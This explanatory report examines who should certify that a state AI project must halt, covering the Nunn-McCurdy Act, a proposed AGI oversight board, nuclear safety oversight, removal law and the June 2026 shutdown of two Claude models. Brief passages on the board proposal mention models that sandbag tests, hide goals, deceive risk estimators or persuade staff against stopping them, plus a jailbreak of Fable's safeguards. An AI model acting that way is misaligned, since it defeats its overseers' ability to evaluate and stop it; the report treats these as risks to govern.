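# Who certifies that a state AI project must stop: scientific panels, inspectors general, legislatures and international bodies

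## What certifying a termination trigger involves

A termination trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires a project to stop if it is met. Some weapons programs and drug trials have one. A government could also attach one to a state AI project, which is a program to develop advanced AI that the government runs or directs, in its own laboratories or through contractors. The trigger is risk-based if the condition is a level of danger, such as a given probability of loss of control. Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it.

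Nobody can measure such a probability directly, so some person or body has to weigh the evidence, much of it probably secret and disputed, and formally state whether the project has reached the limit. That statement is the finding, and whoever makes it is the certifier. The finding is separate from the halt order, the binding instruction to stop, which someone else may issue.

### Government AI projects in late 2026

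In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that equals or exceeds people at every cognitive task. Specifically, it recommended long-term contracting authority and priority in supplies. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, where researchers can train scientific models and run AI agents. The mission is therefore a state AI project, though its stated aim is faster science and the order's deadlines are for getting the platform running.

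The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, 2026, is a task force that builds nothing itself. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, and it answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the group has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibility, which puts the deadline at the start of February 2027. It will also coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead and consult companies, religious organizations and public interest groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Fortune does not list setting or applying a termination trigger among the group's duties.

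When the government forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, it was acting against a private company. Stopping its own project is a different problem, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats as unsolved. This research agenda comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of the present course. It rates a US national project as having a high risk of loss of control and of war. Its roughly 400 open questions include how such a project could recognize that its own strategy is too dangerous, and what safety plan would let it notice this in time. Proposals for an expert board over a government AGI project are one attempt to answer these questions.

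### Five jobs in one law

"Recognizing" the danger is only part of what has to happen. Stopping a project on a condition takes five jobs, which one body may hold or several may share:

1. Setting the threshold, that is, deciding in advance how much is too much.
2. Measuring where the project stands.
3. Making the finding that the project has or has not crossed the threshold.
4. Ordering the halt.
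5. Allowing a restart, and deciding on what terms.

There must also be a default rule, which settles what happens if nobody certifies anything: the project continues, or it stops.

One US law, the Nunn-McCurdy Act, covers all of this. It dates from the early 1980s, when the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile had run far over budget. Schwartz and O'Connor (2016) trace its history in *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, a report for Congress's research service. At first the Department of Defense only had to report large overruns, on the theory that bad publicity would make senior officials ask whether a program was worth its new price. In 2009 Congress added a sanction, under which a major weapons program with a critical overrun ends unless the defense secretary certifies that it should continue.

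Congress sets the threshold. An overrun is critical when the cost per unit rises at least 25% above the program's current baseline estimate, or at least 50% above its original one. Congress added the original baseline to the law in the defense act for fiscal year 2006. Until then, the department could raise a program's baseline and measure overruns from the new figure. After the change, 11 programs that previously had no reportable overruns had them.

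The program's own manager first measures its costs in quarterly reports. The military service's acquisition chief then determines whether a breach has occurred. If it has, the service's civilian head, such as the secretary of the Air Force, notifies Congress. After a critical breach, the defense secretary must determine the root cause and work with the Pentagon's Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation to estimate the costs of the program and its alternatives.

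Then comes the certification. Under section 4376 of Title 10 of the US Code, in the text that govinfo publishes, the secretary "shall terminate the program" unless Congress receives, within 60 days of the due date of a cost report on the breach, a written statement that:

- the program is essential to national security;
- no cheaper alternative would meet the military requirement acceptably;
- the cost-assessment director has found the new estimates reasonable;
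- the program matters more than the programs that must lose money to pay for it;
- its management structure is adequate to control costs.

The term "certify" can be misleading under Nunn-McCurdy, where certifying a program allows it to continue. The service's acquisition chief first determines that costs have crossed the limit. The secretary's certificate then works like an override, since a political authority decides to continue despite that finding, but the law provides for this decision and lists the permissible grounds. If the secretary doesn't certify the program, the default is to end it. The secretary also issues the halt order, so the official responsible for carrying out the default can avoid it by signing a certificate.

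Under section 4377, which covers restarting, a secretary who keeps a program must restructure it to address the causes of the overrun and rescind its latest milestone approval, the permission to be in its current stage of development. The program then needs a new approval before new contracts can be signed or old ones extended. The official who grants these approvals, the milestone decision authority, can make exceptions where the restructuring would otherwise waste resources. PolicyRisk's unofficial copy of the code still showed the presumption of termination in force in April 2026.

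### The Sentinel missile

Northrop Grumman is developing the Sentinel intercontinental ballistic missile to replace the 50-year-old Minuteman III, the land-based part of the US nuclear arsenal. On January 18, 2024, the Air Force notified Congress of a critical breach and put the cost overrun at 37%. By the end of the Pentagon's review in July, the figure had risen to 81%, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM Survives Pentagon Review, But Cost Jumps 81%* reported. The Department of Defense now expected to pay $140.9 billion for a "reasonably modified" program, which implies a 2020 estimate of about $78 billion.

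William LaPlante, the under secretary of defense for acquisition, certified all five points, and the Sentinel program went on. None of the five sets a ceiling on cost, so the test is the same for an overrun of 81% as for one of 26%. LaPlante was also Sentinel's milestone decision authority, so the same official led the review, signed the certification that allowed the program to continue, withdrew its development approval and could restore that approval.

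The wording of the test mattered as much as who applied it, because whoever drafts a test can leave out the largest question. Representative John Garamendi, a leading critic of Sentinel in Congress, objected that the review had not addressed whether the country needs its current number of land-based missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*. The statute did not require the review to address this. The certifier compares the program with cheaper ways of meeting an existing military requirement and can take the requirement itself for granted.

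Nearly two and a half years later, Sentinel still lacked its development approval, though work had continued throughout. In February 2026 the Air Force planned to regain the approval by the end of the year and to field a first capability in the early 2030s (Defense One, 2026). It had not regained the approval by December 5, though an official said this was near (Wolfe, 2026, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*). In September the program stacked a complete inert missile, and *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (Stassis, 2026) gave 2027 for the first flights. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had given March 2028 for the first flight in *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026). It also warned that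 the Minuteman III might have to serve until 2050, 14 years longer than planned.

The Air Force has since changed the design considerably and now intends to dig 450 new silos instead of reusing the old ones. Up to 120 of them could stand on land it does not yet own, and *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reported in October that a new environmental review had begun. The rule therefore forced a rethink but did not stop the program.

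That outcome is typical. GAO counted 74 breaches in 47 programs between 1997 and 2011, but Serbu of Federal News Network reported that GAO could identify only one program that the department had cancelled because of repeated breaches, the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter. Most of those years predate the 2009 sanction, so the count is weak evidence about the present rule. *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet from POGO, an advocacy group that wants the law tightened, lists four terminations among 37 programs with breaches since 2007. That comparison is a little unfair to the law, because Schwartz and O'Connor class 13 of the 37 breaches they list for those years as "significant", a grade that requires only a report. Four terminations among the 24 critical breaches would be one in six.

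### Measuring cost and measuring danger

Nunn-McCurdy is about as easy to certify as a termination trigger can be, because it is based on cost in dollars, with statutory definitions and years of accounts to draw on. Even so, the Sentinel missile program's estimated cost growth rose from 37% to 81% in six months, GAO still said the true cost was uncertain in 2026, and new estimates were not ready that September, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*.

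A program can also register a breach when the price of each weapon has not risen. When the Pentagon cut its order for one small bomb from 24,000 to 12,600, the price of each bomb fell slightly, from $24,000 to $23,000. But the fixed development costs were spread over about half as many bombs, so the official unit cost rose 17% and the program registered a significant breach. Managers can also change a purchase to avoid a breach. Schwartz and O'Connor cite a press report that the Marine Corps cut a planned purchase of attack helicopters from 105 to 58, which the program manager said was done to avoid a critical breach.

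The procedure is also slow. The secretary's certificate can come as late as 255 days after a manager first reasonably believes that a critical breach has occurred. That delay is tolerable for a missile due in the 2030s, but an AI project could train a model, deploy it and begin on its successor in the same time.

Danger is much harder to measure than any of this. No ledger records it, and the event in question may never have happened before. The certifier has to work with a probability, and there is a simple rule for how high the probability must be before a halt makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Let *C* be the cost of a needless halt, and *L* the loss from continuing into a real danger. Halting is a mistake only if the danger is not real, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Continuing is a mistake only if the danger is real, so its expected cost is *pL*.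 Halting is the better choice when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

If the disaster would be 99 times as costly as the needless halt (*L* = 99*C*), the threshold is 1/100, or 1%.

Two experts may accept those costs and still disagree about the evidence, with one putting the risk at 0.5% and the other at 5%. Both regard disaster as improbable, but the project should continue on the lower estimate and stop on the higher one. Experience will not easily show which of them is right. Even if the project could repeat the dangerous step under identical conditions, it would take about 65 uneventful repetitions to shift the odds by a factor of 20 in favor of the lower estimate, and the project may get only one attempt. Whoever appoints one of these experts as certifier, knowing their views, therefore in effect decides whether the project stops.

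The certifier's incentives also affect the threshold for stopping. Suppose the certifier bears only a tenth of *L*, perhaps because most of the loss would fall on other countries or later generations. The comparison is then between *C* and 9.9*C*, and the certifier will wait until the risk reaches about 9%, so neither expert's estimate would produce a halt. A certifier who would take the full blame for a disaster but bear only a tenth of the cost of stopping needlessly would halt at about 0.1%, and so would stop the project on either estimate.

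The rule assumes that a halt removes the danger, which is doubtful if a rival project is running elsewhere. If stopping would avert only half of the loss, the threshold roughly doubles, to 2%. The rule also treats *C* as given, but *C* depends heavily on how restarting works. It is much lower for a three-month pause that ends promptly once the evidence clears the project than for a cancellation, so such a pause makes sense at a much lower probability. Without a procedure for restarting, an official has reason to treat every halt as permanent and to put it off.

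Another reason to keep the five jobs apart is that the probability *p* is a question of evidence, while *C* and *L* are largely questions of value. A legislature that writes "1%" into law makes the value judgment itself and leaves the certifier to estimate *p*. If the law refers only to "unacceptable danger", the certifier must do both. If it then declines to halt the project, outsiders cannot tell whether it thought the risk was low or gave little weight to the people who would bear it.

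### Capture, secrecy and override

Certification can fail through capture, secrecy or override. A certifier is captured when it comes to serve the interests of the project it judges. This can happen without corruption, because people whose colleagues, budget and next job all come from a project tend to worry far more about halting it needlessly than about failing to prevent a disaster. An arrangement like Sentinel's, in which one official is both reviewer and approving authority, leaves room for capture. That does not prove LaPlante judged wrongly, since the Minuteman III is old and the case for replacing it does not depend on who signs the certification.

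Secrecy makes the estimate of *p* less reliable. A project can hide bad test results from its certifier, who then clears it in good faith. Or the certifier may see all the results but be barred from publishing them, so legislators and outside scientists must take the finding on trust. Even Sentinel's costs were only partly disclosed. The Pentagon released no updated total that allowed for future inflation, so the Arms Control Association used the method in an older declassified report to estimate one of $202 billion.

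An override occurs when a political authority, with the evidence already in, continues the project despite the finding, replaces the finding, or replaces the certifier. It is not always an abuse, since elected officials may have good reasons to accept a risk that a technical body would not. Nunn-McCurdy makes an override modestly harder by requiring a named official to sign, on listed grounds, within 60 days, and to send Congress the supporting analysis. This gave Garamendi a document to dispute. Where the law lets a president dismiss the certifier at will, the president can get the same result by appointing a new one, without giving any grounds.

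## An expert board for a government AGI project

Congress could make a certifier harder to replace by creating the post in law and dividing it among several people. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how such a board might work if the US government brought AGI development into a single project under its control. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse wrote the proposal during a Pivotal research fellowship, after interviewing experts in AI safety and governance. She considers how to make such a project less dangerous but takes no position on whether the government should run one.

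Her board would consist of civilian technical experts. An act of Congress would give it binding authority over the project and the same access to data centers, information and staff that on-site contractors have. She contrasts this with the Interim Committee, which advised the president on nuclear energy in 1945. Four physicists advised that committee, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding.

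### Starting and ending a pause

The people working directly with a model will probably notice a danger first. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore let any technical employee, however junior, stop a training run at once. The employee tells a point of contact, who carries out the instruction. Senior staff take turns in this role and stay away from the model while on duty, in case it has become persuasive enough to talk them out of stopping it.

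A longer pause needs more senior approval. In her example, the employee has an hour to justify the pause in writing to the project's internal auditors and risk monitoring team. If the threat looks credible, the matter goes to the board and a senior executive-branch official within several more hours. The board decides whether to resume training or extend the pause, unless someone resolves the problem at a lower level first.

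Toyota has a similar rule on its production lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the line. Sabotage is a greater risk for an AGI project, which a saboteur could halt while pretending to worry about safety. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that requiring senior approval to extend a pause beyond the first hour would limit the harm. She also suggests a weaker version in which employees request a pause and an internal team quickly reviews their request. That would protect better against sabotage but might be too slow if a model could escape control within minutes, a possibility she calls speculative but cannot rule out.

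The president could also order an immediate halt, for example in a diplomatic crisis with a country alarmed by American progress. The order would go through the point of contact, because the data centers would have no outside connection and could not be shut down remotely. Hastings-Woodhouse lists no matching presidential power to restart. She also leaves unclear who would end a halt ordered for diplomatic reasons, since she wants the board to judge technical safety, not strategy.

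### Four checkpoints

Emergency pauses are for surprises. In the ordinary course of development, the default rule is to stop: the project may pass certain checkpoints only if a supermajority of the board votes to let it. There are four:

1. before pre-training, the first and largest stage of training;
2. after pre-training and before post-training, which adapts the model to particular tasks and adds safety features;
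3. before anyone uses the model inside the project, for instance to speed up research;
4. before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each checkpoint, the technical team must present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Hastings-Woodhouse borrows the idea from industries such as nuclear power, where reactor designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. AI has no such accepted figure, so she would have the board choose one for each kind of risk. The board would then both set the threshold and judge whether the system meets it, unless Congress set the threshold itself.

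She concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. One reason is that a model may recognize a test and deliberately underperform on it, or hide its goals. Since the project must stop when the team cannot make its case, she concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. A government that seriously adopted her design would be accepting delay from the start, and one unwilling to wait would have a reason to weaken the safety case.

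Two other bodies would check the project's work. One, the risk monitoring team, would estimate at every checkpoint the probability of each bad outcome if the project moved to the next stage, along with the total risk of catastrophe. It would make no decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse separates the team from the decision-makers because people who must weigh a risk against its benefits may bias their estimate of the risk. A 1983 National Research Council report on hazardous chemicals also distinguished estimating risks from deciding what to do about them, but it did not recommend separate staffs because they might communicate less. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let the team use the project's own models as forecasters, with the board's approval. That seems risky, because a model that can deceive its testers could also mislead the people estimating how dangerous it is.

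The second body is an internal audit team, possibly under a special inspector general, that would check whether the project followed its own safety rules and look for ways its methods could fail. Ordinary inspectors general can demand agency records, issue subpoenas and take reports from whistleblowers, but their offices rarely have the expertise to test AI safety methods. The US has appointed special inspectors general before, for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue program. However, a president can dismiss an inspector general too.

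### How the voting rule works

Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify how many members the board has or how many votes approval requires. Suppose the board has five members and needs four votes to approve a step. Each member independently spots a real danger with probability 0.7 and wrongly objects to a safe step with probability 0.2.

A dangerous step goes ahead only if at least four members miss the danger, which each does with probability 0.3:

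5(0.3)⁴(0.7) + (0.3)⁵ ≈ 0.031

The board blocks a safe step if at least two members object:

1 − (0.8)⁵ − 5(0.2)(0.8)⁴ ≈ 0.263

If the law instead lets the project proceed unless four members vote to halt it, the same people produce very different results:

| Rule | Dangerous steps that go ahead | Safe steps blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Four votes needed to proceed | 3% | 26% |
| Simple majority | 16% | 6% |
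| Four votes needed to halt | 47% | 0.7% |

So "a supermajority must agree" can describe either a very cautious board or one that misses nearly half of all dangers. To choose between the two supermajority rules, let *q* be the share of steps that are dangerous, with *L* and *C* again standing for the loss from a real danger and the cost of a needless halt. Requiring four votes to proceed stops an extra 44.1% of dangerous steps and blocks an extra 25.6% of safe ones, so it is the better rule when

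0.441*qL* > 0.256(1 − *q*)*C*.

If *L* is again 99 times *C*, it is better as long as more than about one step in 170 is dangerous.

The cautious rule has a political drawback, however. If one step in 100 is dangerous, the board will block about 27 safe steps for every dangerous one it stops, and officials who want to proceed can cite a long list of apparent false alarms. A model that is safe throughout must also pass at least four votes, and has only about a 30% chance of passing them all without a block, though a blocked team can return with a better safety case.

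These figures hold only if members make mistakes independently, which is unlikely. People with the same training tend to share assumptions about which dangers are plausible. If they all read the same test results, one misleading result can fool them all. Members who come from the same employer, or hope to work for it later, may all be reluctant to offend it. Suppose the five members think exactly alike on half of all questions and judge independently on the rest. The share of dangerous steps that go ahead then rises from 3% to about 17%, even though each member is as accurate as before.

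Dangers that don't show in the test results are worse, because all five members will miss them. Suppose the model conceals the problem this well in one dangerous case out of five. Even if each member spots the remaining dangers 87.5% of the time, which keeps each member's overall accuracy at 0.7, about 20% of dangerous steps will go ahead. Adding members who read the same results would not help catch the hidden dangers.

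The small number of suitable candidates makes shared errors more likely. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a few independent safety organizations such as METR and Redwood Research, and people who test defense technology. She warns against treating a strong publication record in machine learning as a qualification. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk, and familiarity with those concepts strongly predicted how experts perceived the risk. Choosing members for their knowledge of catastrophic risk would therefore also tend to select for a particular opinion of it. The defense testers would add some variety, but the board would also need its own tests.

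### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Hastings-Woodhouse models her board's membership partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the sites where the Department of Energy builds and maintains nuclear weapons. The comparison is close because the department both runs these secret, dangerous sites and regulates their safety.

Congress created the safety board in 1988. Under the statute, as reprinted by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2023), the president appoints five civilian experts in nuclear safety with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president choose. Members may not work for the department or its contractors, or have significant financial ties to them. They may serve at most two five-year terms.

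The board can issue subpoenas, station inspectors at the sites and require reports from the energy secretary, but it cannot stop work. It recommends safety measures, and the secretary must respond but may reject them. Under the statute, the board's review of a new facility may not even delay construction. This is the main thing Hastings-Woodhouse would change.

Formal rejections seem to be rare. AllGov's undated profile, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, states that the department had never formally rejected a recommendation. The department has since rejected at least one, Recommendation 2019-2, on the safety of the Savannah River tritium facilities. But a count of formal rejections understates how often the department fails to follow the board's recommendations, because it can accept one and then not carry it out. In the first half of 2026, it met none of the commitments due or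 overdue under its plans for carrying out the board's open recommendations.

The law also entitles the board to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary for its work. The department cooperated for most of three decades, and in July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) had no denials from the previous six months to report to Congress. But in a March 2026 memorandum to the sites, two senior department officials argued that the board's staff had sometimes sought more than the law allows and that the department had to protect its internal deliberations. They told site managers to withhold anything they thought might be outside the board's authority until headquarters had reviewed the request.

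The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) replied in an April 29 letter to the energy secretary that the law leaves the board to decide what access it needs. The department had disputed the board's access in much the same way in 2018, and Congress responded by amending the statute to confirm the board's rights.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that its problems with access were "the most significant in its history". By July the Department of Energy had explicitly denied eight of the board's requests in six months. The denials covered schedules for hazardous nuclear experiments in Nevada and the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from safety rules at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas. The board also had to abandon, at least for now, a review of equipment that protects nuclear explosives at Pantex from stray electricity. In November,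 Neugeboren (2026) reported on the continuing dispute over the Nevada site in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*. The public also sees less, because the board stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it worked with the department on a review of sensitive content, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*.

Hastings-Woodhouse's default rule would give the project a reason to share evidence with the board. When an advisory board loses access, the work continues without its advice, but a project that needs the board's approval has to show it enough evidence to get four votes. The project could still leave out the worst results, so the board would need its own access to the model and the staff.

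The safety board has also lost most of its members. It needs three for a quorum and had already fallen short in October 2023, under President Biden. A new member arrived in 2024, but from January 2025 the board had only two (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). Patricia Lee became the only member when acting chairman Thomas Summers's second term ended in October 2025. Her term runs until October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). She was still the only member in July 2026, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026).

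The board can still make formal recommendations through its chair for up to a year after losing its quorum. The Spokesman-Review reported in October 2025 that this power would lapse by January unless new members joined. Since then the board has been able to give only informal advice, which the secretary has no duty to answer. Some department officials cited the missing quorum as a reason not to respond to the board's requests, though Lee argued that the duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum.

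The board shrank this far because one member stepped down, Summers's term ran out, and nobody replaced them. No member was dismissed. The law requires the president to nominate a successor within 180 days of a term's end or explain the delay to a Senate committee, with further explanations at least every 90 days, but the seats stayed empty.

The effect of vacancies on an AGI board would depend on its voting rule. If the law required four votes to proceed, a board with one member could approve nothing, and a president who wanted the project to continue would have to fill the seats. If it required four-fifths of the sitting members, the one remaining member could approve everything alone and, on the figures above, would miss 30% of dangers. If it required four votes to halt the project, a board with fewer than four members could not halt it.

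### Tenure after Trump v. Slaughter

Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify how long members of the AGI board would serve or who could dismiss them. She considers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission perhaps the closest analogy for a board with binding powers. Its five commissioners set binding safety policy for civilian reactors, and by law the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

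In June 2025 President Trump removed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson. House Democrats called the firing illegal in a letter to the energy secretary, according to the American Nuclear Society's *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025). The article also mentions reports that a staffer from the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting initiative, told the commission's leaders to expect to give blanket approval to reactor projects from the energy and defense departments. Secure tenure is meant to help members resist this kind of pressure.

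A similar dismissal had already led to a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In March 2025 Trump fired commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, and the administration said her service was inconsistent with its priorities. The law creating the FTC has the same three grounds for removal, and Trump cited none of them, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the firing by six votes to three on June 29 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The court ruled that the FTC's protection violated the separation of powers and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect such officials.

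The ruling has limits. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC's work is clearly executive and that the court did not need to define the outer bounds of executive power, according to Ballotpedia. Officials whose function has traditionally belonged outside the executive branch may still be protected from removal, HR Dive explained. On the same day, the court restricted the president's power to remove governors of the Federal Reserve, partly because of the long tradition of independent monetary policy.

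An AI board could not appeal to any such tradition. If it could order the government to stop its own project, it would be hard to deny that it exercised executive power, so a president could probably dismiss its members at will. A purely advisory board would have a better claim to protection from dismissal, because it would make no decisions. Congress may therefore be able to give a board either secure tenure or the power to stop the project, but probably not both. Even the nuclear safety board's statute sets fixed terms without listing grounds for removal, so copying it would not give an AGI board secure tenure.

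Congress could still make dismissal less useful by authorizing each new stage of the project only after four of the board's five members had voted for it. A president who fired two members would then be unable to proceed until the Senate confirmed a replacement. The law would also have to bar temporary appointees, or the president could fill the seats at once. Even then, a friendly Senate might confirm compliant members, and a court might see the condition as an unlawful restraint on the president. Congress would also have to keep the condition in force under pressure, which it has not always done with similar conditions.

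### The case for presidential control

Voters can punish a president who runs a reckless project or needlessly stops a valuable one, but they can't vote out a board of experts. The board's decisions would also go well beyond technical matters. Hastings-Woodhouse admits there is no clear line between judging a model's safety and deciding how to use it. Members who fear a rival's progress may accept more risk, and a halt could alter the balance of power between countries. It is reasonable to want an elected official to be accountable for such large decisions.

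Another argument against a board is that it divides command. In his opinion, Roberts recalled that the drafters of the Constitution had considered a council but chosen a single president. They believed that dividing executive power made government slower and less able to keep secrets, and that it "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility" (quoted in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Deals Massive Blow to the Deep State*). The nuclear safety board's record gives this some support. Earlier reviews found that the board had become less effective largely because its members worked together so badly, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). A divided AGI board could likewise leave a project idle in a crisis, with no single person to blame.

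Justice Elena Kagan took the opposing view in September 2025, when the court let Slaughter's removal stand while the case continued. She warned that the president might "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence" (BBC, *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*). An official whom the president can fire at any time has a reason to give the answer the president wants. Elections are also a weak check on a secret project, because voters cannot judge evidence they never see, and a loss of control might be irreversible even if they later voted the president out.

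Unity of command is a stronger reason to let the president order a halt than to let the president make the finding. Congress could leave the finding to the board and let the president override it in a signed statement, much as the defense secretary can under the Nunn-McCurdy Act. The statement would have to include the board's estimate of the risk. This arrangement would stop fewer dangerous steps than a binding vote, but it might be easier to defend in court and would give a president less reason to fire the board's members.

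## The US order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026

The US government has already found a danger in a private company's AI system and ordered a halt. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from giving foreigners access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and the department withdrew its order 18 days later. The order restricted who could use the models but left Anthropic free to develop new ones, and Anthropic and its customers bore most of the cost. Stopping a state AI project would halt development, and the state would bear most of the cost. As they would with a state project, officials had to decide how much danger was too much, using evidence that few people saw.

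### The executive order of June 2

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order on the same subject, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed it, after consulting other officials.

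That finding does not trigger a halt. The developer of a covered model may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other partners. This part of the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, but Trump rejected it because he feared it would stifle innovation.

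### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organizations that use it to defend their own systems, while Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the government had helped test the new safeguards, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch.

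*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the fullest reconstruction of events, cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

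Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day and added that other companies' models worried him too. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

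The two sides disagree about how much chance Anthropic had to respond. A person familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes and no earlier warning of a national security threat. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that officials told Politico they had spent hours asking for cooperation and used export controls as a last resort. Both accounts could be roughly true, since everything happened within a day.

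### Who made the finding

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which cited two legal powers that the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, under a regulation, lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a license for an item if there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will be diverted to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

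"Unacceptable" sets no numerical threshold, so Lutnick had to judge both how likely diversion was and how much of that risk to tolerate. He named the danger in the letter but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Newstimes (2026). The restrictions also went far beyond the stated danger, applying to foreign nationals from every country, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off Americans too.

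It is unclear whose judgment was behind the order Lutnick signed. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials made the decision after talking with Jassy and that Trump approved it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to S&P Global (2026).

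Yet CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the later safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If that is accurate, someone other than the government's own testers decided that the remaining risk was unacceptable. Both judgments could be right, because a dangerous enough model may pose too much risk even with strong safeguards. But nobody has made that argument in a published assessment.

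The June 2 order had given the Commerce Department only a consulting role in the new tests, which did not exist yet. Officials were also competing for control. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision to take the models offline arbitrary because it was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold.

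### The disputed evidence

Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on the evening of the shutdown. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and that the letter contained no details. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It said the technique had revealed a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could find without any bypass.

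On June 30, Anthropic disclosed a detail missing from its first statement, that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. But the company said every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If this is right, Chinese military intelligence would not have needed Claude for anything in Amazon's report, and taking Fable offline would have prevented very little harm. Anthropic made the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Outside the company, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

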